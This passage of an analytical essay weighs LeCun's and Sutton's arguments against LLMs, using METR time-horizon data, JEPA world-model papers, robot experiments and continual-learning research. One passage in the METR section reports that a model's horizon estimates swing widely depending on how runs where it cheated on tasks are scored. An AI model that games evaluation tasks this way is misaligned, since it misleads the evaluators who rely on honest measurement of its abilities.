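Whether LLMs can plan depends on what planning means. LeCun hardened his position in a January 2026 interview quoted by New Savanna, saying that a system that predicts the results of its actions can plan, and that LLMs "absolutely cannot do that". The same article reports his view that mistakes pile up on complex tasks like cars after a highway collision. If planning means ordering steps towards a distant goal and changing them when one fails, coding agents were already doing it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, that month, the best model tested succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. LeCun may mean something narrower, a search through outcomes predicted by a dedicated world model, which is the design he wants to build. Ordinary LLMs do not plan in that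 sense, but this is a claim about how they work, and it leaves unclear which tasks he expects them to fail.

### METR's time horizons

The best evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

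P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty. It is not the time an agent spends working, which is typically several times shorter than the human time.

GPT-2's horizon was two seconds in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes in early 2025, a doubling about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can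 now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies a per-token error rate, e, of about seven in a million. Either training has made individual tokens that reliable, or agents correct many of their mistakes, as coding agents visibly do. Even if the formula were right, it would set no fixed limit on length, because halving e doubles the length a model can manage. The horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2.

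Success also declines much more gradually with task length than LeCun's formula implies. If an agent had a constant chance of a fatal error per hour of human work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated these horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and about one hour. It later revised the 14.5 hours to 12 after correcting an error in its analysis. The fitted curve accounts for some of the gradual decline.

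METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a reason, which is that the model's failures seem to depend mostly on the task and much less on chance errors during a run. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If errors struck independently at each step and each run had an even chance of success overall, the model would succeed in six runs out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks.

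People also fail more often on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should be compared with human reliability at each task length, not with a fixed 50% success rate. METR puts less weight on its data on human failures because participants had little incentive to finish the long tasks.

The exact horizons are unreliable. By mid-2026 only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out, and over 270 if cheating counted as success.

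The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, each doubling doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

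METR's original tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, which makes mistakes easier to find than in most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam infers the longer figure from models' scores on a broader index of benchmarks, so the ratio is rough, but even a 13-fold gap would be large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar shortfall. The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

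### Discrete symbols and a continuous world

LeCun's strongest remaining argument is that video is harder to predict than language. In a 2025 debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he said that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, so a network can give every possible next token a probability. He said the next second of video has no such dictionary because the possible futures are "basically an infinite list". On this view, language models' success in mathematics and programming is unsurprising, and it is little evidence that they could handle work in a kitchen, where some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, cannot be undone and no program checks the work. He often points out that robots still cannot reliably clear a dinner table.

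Brown replied that simple objectives can produce complex abilities, as reproduction did in evolution, and that he saw no sign of progress levelling off. Operating a computer is an intermediate case, since the model receives pixels as input but acts through discrete clicks and keystrokes, most of which it can undo. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

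In METR's November results, models designed no new AI evaluations that its staff judged useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks can be done entirely in text, so LeCun's distinction between discrete and continuous data does not explain the failures. A better explanation may be that nobody can check such work quickly and automatically, which makes it hard to train models to do it with RL. Physical work is often hard to check this way too, but so are choosing a research direction and judging an argument, and a world model trained on video would not obviously help with either of those.

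## World models as the successor LeCun expects

LeCun's proposed successor to the LLM would predict how its possible actions would affect the world, then choose the actions with the best predicted results. He described the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), five months before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that almost all of its ideas came from other people and that he was proposing a way to fit them together. Researchers have since built parts of the design, while others have pursued rival kinds of world model or trained robots with models derived from LLMs.

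### The 2022 design

The design has six modules. The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the current state of the world. The world model takes that description and a possible action, and predicts the next state. The cost module gives each state, real or predicted, a number that is high if the system should avoid that state. Designers permanently fix one part of the cost, such as a penalty for a low battery, while another part learns to estimate future costs. The actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the current task.

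To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model works out the states they would lead to, one after another:

sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the action at step t. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states, and the actor changes the sequence to bring the total down. After several rounds, the system carries out only the first action or the first few, observes what happened and plans again. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. The difference is that they have usually written the model and the cost function themselves, whereas LeCun wants the system to learn the model and much of the cost.

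LeCun gives the example of a car taking a bend too fast. A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn that the car will skid, but one with a good model of physics could predict the skid without any attempts. Since planning is slow, the system can also train a second network to produce the planned actions directly, turning a practised skill into a habit.

LeCun proposed a stack of world models because it is impractical to plan a journey to work by predicting a fraction of a second at a time. The top model would make rough predictions over long periods (drive to the station, catch the train), and each model below it would fill in more detail, down to the movement of muscles. He did not say how the configurator, which he called the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

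LeCun wrote of LLMs in 2022 that "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible". That claim soon looked wrong, because by the end of the year people were giving ChatGPT goals in plain English.

### How JEPA learns

LeCun's proposal for training the world model is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. Suppose that y is a short video and x is the same video with patches removed. One network, the encoder, turns x into a set of numbers called a representation. A second encoder does the same for y. A predictor then receives the representation of x and tries to work out the representation of the missing patches. In V-JEPA 2, a version that Meta released in 2025, the loss is

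L = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

where E and Ē are the two encoders, P is the predictor, m marks which patches are missing, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The training software calculates this loss only for the missing patches.

A model that had to fill in missing pixels would be judged on details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a windy day. Early video models averaged over the possibilities, which produced blurry images. JEPA avoids this because its encoders determine what the representation contains, and they can make it easier to predict by leaving out details such as the leaves. The representation can still be larger than the original frame. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers to represent a frame of about 197,000 pixel values.

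The drawback is that the encoders can also give every video the same representation, so that the predictor is always right but the model has learned nothing. This failure is known as collapse. An LLM cannot collapse in this way because training cannot change the tokens it has to predict. One remedy is to train the model to tell mismatched pairs from matching ones, but LeCun thinks this may take far too many pairs. He prefers to make the representations informative, for example by requiring each number in a representation to vary from one video to the next and not to duplicate the others. V-JEPA 2 instead trains E and P directly and makes Ē a running average of earlier versions of E. This works in practice, though Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why.

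A JEPA may also leave out something important because it is hard to predict. When a car approaches a fork in the road, an observer may not know which way it will turn, but a driver behind it needs to consider both. LeCun's 2022 design handles this with an extra input, z, which stands for whatever x does not reveal. The error for a pair is then

F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where s_x and s_y are the two representations and D is the distance between them. If z = 0 means left and z = 1 means right, the model can treat both turns as plausible.

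Neither V-JEPA 2 nor LeWorldModel has this input, so each predicts a single future for a given action. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a JEPA that can represent several futures, but the evidence for it is limited to theory and toy experiments. This is a large gap, given LeCun's own objection that video has endless possible futures.

### From photographs to a robot arm

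Meta's I-JEPA, published in 2023, learned by predicting the representations of hidden parts of photographs. A simple classifier trained on the output of its frozen encoder identified the objects in ImageNet photographs with 79.3% accuracy. A similar-sized model that predicted pixels scored 77.2% after more than five times as many passes through the data. This is evidence for LeCun's approach, though the gain in accuracy was small.

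*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) extended the method to video with a model called V-JEPA. V-JEPA was better at recognising movement, scoring 74.3% on a set of clips of people handling objects, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2, a leading image model. DINOv2 scored higher on still photographs, 86.1% to 80.0%.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) report these comparisons in *V-JEPA 2*. They then trained a larger version on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Scaling helped only a little. Using eleven times as many videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1 percentage point, and roughly tripling the model's size added another 1.5 points.

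The robot experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing the 2022 design on a real machine. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. The recordings included failures, and no labels marked which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then ran the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the data. A person supplied a photograph of the desired result. At each step, the model sampled 800 possible actions, predicted the outcome of each, and concentrated its next samples around the best. After ten rounds, it chose an action, and the arm moved by up to about 13 centimetres.

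The table shows success rates over 20 attempts at each task. Octo is a robot policy, a network that turns camera images into movements without predicting what those movements will do.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
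| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, and it follows the pattern LeCun expects of human learning, a long period of watching followed by a little practice. But Octo was a weak baseline. It has about 93 million parameters, while π0, a policy the start-up Physical Intelligence had announced months earlier, has more than 3 billion.

Assran and colleagues also did part of the planning themselves. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the model photographs of two intermediate goals, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, and the software switched between goals on a fixed schedule. That may be why the robot did better at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it alone. The model planned only one step ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

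Longer plans are difficult partly because each prediction builds on the last and errors accumulate. A world model does not remove this problem, which LeCun also sees in LLMs. His design deals with it much as a coding agent does, by acting, checking the result and planning again.

A later version, V-JEPA 2.1, improved grasping on a real robot by 20 percentage points. Touch seems to help further. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that learned about touch mostly from video of hands and objects. The planner grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 for a planner using V-JEPA 2.1. On a second task, the scores were 42 and 23.

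### Simpler training, and JEPA for text

Most recent work by LeCun's collaborators has tried to make JEPAs easier to train. In *LeJEPA* (2025), Randall Balestriero and LeCun argued that the best representations form a Gaussian cloud, spread equally in every direction, and proposed a way to enforce this. Maes and colleagues used it to train a world model with only two terms in its loss:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

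Here zₜ₊₁ is the representation of the next frame, ẑₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction of it, and Z is a batch of representations. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. A collapsed model would map every frame to the same point, which SIGReg penalizes heavily. Only λ needs much tuning, whereas the closest earlier method had six such settings.

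The model, LeWorldModel, has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It plans up to 48 times faster than a world model built on a large pretrained vision network. Its success rate at pushing a block into position was 18% higher than that of the closest earlier JEPA. All the tests were simple simulations, such as moving between two rooms or shifting a cube with a robot arm, so they give little evidence of how the model would perform in a real setting such as a kitchen.

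*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites a proof that a world model of this type recovers the true hidden variables of a system, provided that the system's rules stay the same and random noise is simply added to each step. Real environments often break both conditions. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed that current models are still brittle. *GURU* treats a JEPA world model as "one carefully bounded component" of a larger system.

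Researchers have also applied the idea to language. In *LLM-JEPA* (2025), Hai Huang, LeCun and Balestriero treated an English description and the matching code as two views of the same thing. They trained language models to predict the representation of one from the other, as well as the next token. This improved several open models on tasks such as writing database queries. The improved models were still LLMs, however, and no JEPA trained without token prediction has come close to matching an LLM at conversation or programming.

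### World models that generate video

Google DeepMind, World Labs and others build the kind of world model that LeCun advises against, one that generates what a camera would see. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. *Atlas* (2026), from World Labs, the start-up led by Fei-Fei Li, introduces a model that handles text, images, video and 3D together and generates up to a minute of video from a few pictures. World Labs says the model keeps improving with more training computation.

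Modern video generators weaken LeCun's argument about pixels. He is right that nobody can predict how every leaf will move, but these models learn a range of possible futures and sample one, so the leaves only need to look plausible. Sampling one future also avoids the blur that comes from averaging many. His remaining argument is mostly that generating this detail takes extra computation and doesn't help a planner.

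JEPA was much faster in the one direct comparison. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to control the arm in one of the two laboratories. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action from rounds of 80 samples, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with ten times as many, making it about 150 times faster per sample. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. The two tied at 20% when grasping the box. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had used Cosmos for robot control before, so a team that specialised in it might have done better.

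An agent can also practise inside a generated world, then act in the real environment without using that world to plan each step. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system trained on recorded play, learned this way to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, but the task is far longer than any that JEPA planners have tried.

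### Robots that learn from language models

A vision-language-action model starts as an LLM that can also interpret images. Developers then train it on robot recordings until it can turn an instruction and a camera view into movements. It usually does not search through predicted outcomes, so it lacks the planning that LeCun considers essential.

*V-JEPA Policy* (2026) compares a policy built on V-JEPA representations with three vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks. In six tasks, the robot puts an object into a cabinet, drawer or microwave and closes it. In five others, it moves an object from a cutting board to a container. The table gives the average success rates for both groups of tasks.

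| Policy | Put away and close | Move from cutting board |
|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | 62% | 62% |
| V-JEPA Policy, pretrained predictor | 61% | 57% |
| V-JEPA Policy, trained from scratch | 58% | 51% |
| StarVLA-π | 42% | 46% |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 25% | 57% |

The JEPA policy is competitive, but the best LLM-derived policy is at least as good. Pretraining the part that predicts future representations improved both averages, which suggests that learning to predict is useful even when the robot does not plan by search.

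Some teams combine the two approaches. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model, which raised its success rate on LIBERO, a standard simulated test, by 7.4%. When a real robot had to put a bowl on a plate, the combined model beat the original with a fifth as many training examples. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports that its hybrid and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 each picked up a banana in about half of ten attempts. When a grasp failed, π0.5 did not try again, because its robot data contained no examples of second attempts. The hybrid did try again, which the paper attributes to the human videos in its training data.

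These results support part of LeCun's case. Robots can learn things from video that text and robot recordings leave out, and predicting representations is a good way to learn them. But in these hybrids, JEPA improves a model derived from an LLM, which is far from making LLMs obsolete.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs to build world models. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and Tech Times describes it as one of the best-funded contrarian bets in AI.

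AMI had announced no product by late September. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, as saying the company was in a "research and building phase". Rabbat, who helped lead the V-JEPA 2 project at Meta, would not discuss product plans. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. LeCun and his collaborators continue to publish research, but *LeWorldModel*, for example, lists universities and Samsung as its authors' employers, so it is not evidence of what AMI has built.

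A year without a product is normal for a research company, and OpenAI took much longer to release one. But it means outsiders cannot yet compare anything from AMI with an LLM.

Others have made similar bets. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) profiles Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs. The investment shows that others share LeCun's doubts, but it is weak evidence that he is right, since investors have put far more money into LLMs.

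### The car and the domestic robot

One of LeCun's favourite tests is whether a car can learn to drive as quickly as a teenager, and no company has a car that can do this yet. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies JEPA to driving, but this is still research.

Waymo's driverless cars, which needed far more practice, also rely on detailed maps and several kinds of sensor. The company has used both kinds of model that LeCun criticises. In December 2025 it described a driving system that includes a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, and two months later it introduced a simulator built on Genie 3.

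The domestic robot is a better example for LeCun. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots running its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never seen, though they often made mistakes. That October, the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid for the home and said that its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. A robot that needs a remote operator does not meet LeCun's standard. But π0.5 is built partly on a language model, and it has attempted much more in real homes than any JEPA planner has. The best-known results from JEPA planners involve moving cups and boxes on a table.

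### The five-year forecasts

In 2023, LeCun gave LLMs a shelf life of five years, which ends in May 2028. In late 2025, the newsletter ARPU repeated a Wall Street Journal quotation in which he said that world models would be the dominant AI architecture "within three to five years", or between late 2028 and late 2030. In June 2026, he told Bloomberg that LLMs would be largely obsolete within five years, which puts the deadline at June 2031, about three years later than the one he gave in 2023.

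LeCun's earliest date for being on a good path to human-level intelligence has also moved, from 2030 to 2031. In a 2026 lecture, he still put it five years away and said the problem was almost certainly harder than researchers think (Brown University, 2026). The later date is compatible with the forecast about LLMs, since a world model could replace them in most uses without matching a person.

None of these deadlines has passed, so none of the forecasts has failed. Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk’s xAI a ‘failure’* reports that LeCun still considers LLMs useful for coding and mathematics, and does not expect reliable general-purpose agents until agents are based on world models. If coding and mathematics are exceptions to his forecast, "largely obsolete" has to refer to everything else, including search, writing and customer service.

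A fair test in 2031 would be whether most people and companies who use AI for such work have switched to systems without a pretrained token predictor at their core. A language model with a JEPA attached would not count. On the evidence up to December 2026, such a switch looks unlikely, because world models would have to go from moving objects on a table to replacing LLMs at work done mostly in language within four and a half years, while LLMs are also improving quickly. The forecast that world models will become important in robotics is much more likely to come true, but someone who thinks LLMs have a long future could accept it too.

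## Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Like LeCun, he thinks an intelligent system needs a model of what its actions will do, but his own objection to LLMs is that they learn from what people have written and their weights stop changing before anyone uses them. Sutton wants an agent that learns from its own experience for as long as it runs.

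### Goals and ground truth

Sutton set out the argument in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. It starts from his view that an LLM, being trained on text, mimics people, who have models of the world. In his view, the LLM learns to predict what a person would say in a situation rather than what would happen.

Sutton also says that an LLM has no goal. When Patel suggested that its goal was to predict the next token, Sutton answered that this could not count as a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't affect them or anything else. He likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so for him a system without goals is not intelligent.

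Sutton argues that without a goal, no action is better than any other. A chess program, for example, has the goal of winning, so it can learn from whether it wins or loses. In his view LLMs have no goal, so nothing that happens after an LLM responds can show that the response was wrong, and the LLM has no ground truth to learn from during use. Sutton concludes that a pretrained LLM cannot even provide a prior, an initial belief that experience later corrects, because there is no truth for the belief to be about.

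The first premise is too strong. Text includes weather records, laboratory results and the output of computer programs, and a network that predicts these well has to predict what happened. Patel pointed out that, when asked, a model will also predict how a user will respond. Sutton agreed, but said that the model would not be surprised to be wrong, because nothing in it would change. The weights do stay the same, but models react to surprises within a conversation, for example by dropping a method that is not working. This adjustment lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context.

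The premise about goals fits pretraining much better than RL, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that they had, in some way, the goal of finding a proof. He considers mathematics a special case because it involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

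In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that continual learning from the real world may well be a better approach to AI. But he calls Sutton's account of LLMs essentialism, in which people insist that LLMs can never do something because they lack some property, even while the models are doing it.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's argument also draws on his reading of the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on what researchers knew about words and the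 vocal tract. Sutton wrote that researchers keep building in knowledge because it always helps at first, but that it later holds them back.

Sutton thinks LLMs only partly fit the essay, though many people cite it as a reason to scale them up. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he called them both a positive and a negative example. They made it possible to use an enormous amount of computation, but their knowledge comes from people, and the internet is finite. He expects systems that gather their own data to overtake LLMs.

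Sutton thinks synthetic data would not help because any program that generates it is tiny compared with the world. Khurram Javed, his former student, adds that human experts have to decide which generated data is good. For example, if a company wanted a drone that navigated by echolocation, someone would first have to work out what data to train it on.

Not all of the essay's examples support Sutton's reading. The winning speech systems learned from huge amounts of human speech that people had transcribed, while the losing systems used knowledge that researchers had put in by hand. In this respect, LLMs look more like the winning systems.

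Go is a better precedent for Sutton. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing itself, surpassed it. But AlphaGo had already beaten the best human players, so starting from human data did not limit it to human-level play.

### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton envisions an agent that learns from a continuous stream of sensation, action and reward, with no separate training phase. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, such as what will follow a given action, so it can test what it knows against what happens next. The reward can be almost anything, such as winning for a chess program or nuts for a squirrel. Sutton would also reward the agent for improving its understanding of its environment.

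The agent has four parts. A perception component identifies the agent's situation, and a policy chooses what to do. A value function estimates how well things are going. A transition model does much the same job as LeCun's world model.

Rewards can be very rare. The founder of a start-up may work for ten years before selling it, and needs to know much sooner which decisions were good. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, solves this by moving each prediction towards the one that comes after it:

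V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the future reward the agent expects from state s, and r is the reward it gets when it moves to the next state, s′. The step size α sets how far one update moves the estimate. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. It values its position at 0.5, meaning a 50% chance of winning. Then it captures a knight and values the new position at 0.7. The capture earns no reward, so the term in brackets is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the value of the earlier position rises to 0.52. The program has therefore learned something before the game ends, and the rise also reinforces the move that led to it.

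If a later game reaches the 0.52 position from a position valued at 0.5, the earlier position's value rises by 0.1 × 0.02, to 0.502. Increases in value therefore spread to earlier positions slowly, one step at a time, though some variants update many earlier positions at once. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used TD learning to reach roughly the level of the best human backgammon players.

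Patel doubted that a single number could carry enough information to teach a new employee, for example, what each client likes and how the company works. Sutton replied that the agent learns from everything it senses, and that most of this information goes into the transition model.

Sutton acknowledged a bigger problem with generalisation, which means using what an agent learned in one state to act well in another. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he told Patel. In his view, when deep learning generalises well, it is because researchers adjusted the system until it did. If so, his own proposal needs an advance that nobody has yet made.

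### The era of experience and the big world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) presented the programme more optimistically. David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton argued that AI had used up, or would soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. New theorems and scientific discoveries are not in that data anyway. They expected future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of single conversations.

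They emphasize where rewards come from. If an expert reads a cake recipe and rates it, the reward reflects the expert's opinion, and the agent can never discover a recipe that experts underrate. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is "grounded" in the result. For a goal such as getting fitter, a second network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust how it combines them based on the user's satisfaction.

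Silver and Sutton also argued that an agent that only imitates human reasoning inherits human mistakes. If it had been trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits. People replaced such explanations by running experiments, and an agent would need to do the same.

OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's outline of such an agent. *The OaK Architecture* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2025) lists three distinctive features. Every component keeps learning, the system learns a separate step size for each weight, and the agent keeps inventing abstractions in five steps. It constructs a feature of its experience, such as "the door is open", and sets itself the subtask of making that feature true. It then learns a way of behaving that achieves this (an "option"), learns a model of where the option leads, and plans with that model.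 It can then treat opening a door as one step in a plan, without planning each hand movement. LeCun's hierarchy of world models is meant to solve the same problem, but he left open how it would find its subgoals, whereas OaK proposes a procedure for finding them.

Sutton told Sequoia that the field had "no instances" of a system learning a model and then planning with it. DeepMind's MuZero had done so for Go, chess and Atari games in 2019, and V-JEPA 2 has since done it with a robot arm. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered for itself, and this narrower claim is easier to defend.

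Sutton and Javed argue that agents must keep learning because the world is vastly more complex than any agent, which they call the big world hypothesis. This would be true if only because the world contains other agents, since two equally complex minds could not fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. For example, an assistant cannot learn in advance, from any training set, how a particular client likes to work.

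This is a good argument that an assistant must learn during use, but it does not show that the learning has to change the weights, since a model can also use information in its context. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but thinks the weights must change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A page of notes would probably not be enough to produce such a change in a basic skill.

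### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A company could already update an LLM's weights after every conversation, but neural networks tend to learn badly this way. Training on new material can damage what the network learned before (catastrophic forgetting), and the network can gradually become worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, studied plasticity, a network's ability to learn, in the Nature paper *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was losing plasticity. Networks with ordinary training got up to 88% right on early tasks,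 but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 classes of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first the earlier training helped. By the end, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes. Forgetting was not the cause, because the network kept training on the old classes.

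The effect was strongest in RL. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm that companies have also used to train LLMs on human feedback. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and after the first change the ant did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode.

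Inside the networks, many units had become inactive or were duplicating one another. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. It keeps a running score for each unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum is over the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit with a low score has little influence on the next layer. The algorithm gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. New units are safe from replacement for a set period. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one every 200 updates.

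This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. With a small penalty on large weights, the ant's performance on the changing floor declined little or not at all.

It is less clear how much of this applies to LLMs. By itself, the penalty on large weights kept networks improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and developers routinely train LLMs with a similar penalty. In another test, which used scrambled images of digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones but still lost some. Dohare and colleagues said that a systematic study of LLMs would have been too expensive.

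The study also does not support Sutton's remark to Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His cure combines continual backpropagation with the separate step sizes planned for OaK. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them. This method is plausible, but he and Javed described no experiment in which it worked on a large model. Javed thinks developers could not add it to an existing LLM and would have to train a new one with it from the start.

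Companies have found partial solutions. Javed counts the coding tool Cursor as an example of continual learning, because it updates its autocomplete model with data from many users at once. Training on large batches reduces the damage to old knowledge, but it cannot teach one person's copy of the model something that only that person needs. Agents can also keep notes as a substitute, but this is not yet reliable. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes a test with recurring puzzles in which the notes agents chose to keep saved them almost nothing.

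A recent result supports both sides. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found AI agents less reliable when their environment was not reset between tasks, as it is in most benchmarks. Sutton would expect this of systems trained on short, separate episodes. But RL on sequences of tasks made the agents more reliable, including on tasks they had not trained on. This suggests developers can fix at least part of the problem by changing how they train agents, without a new kind of network.

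### Reinforcement learning on top of language models

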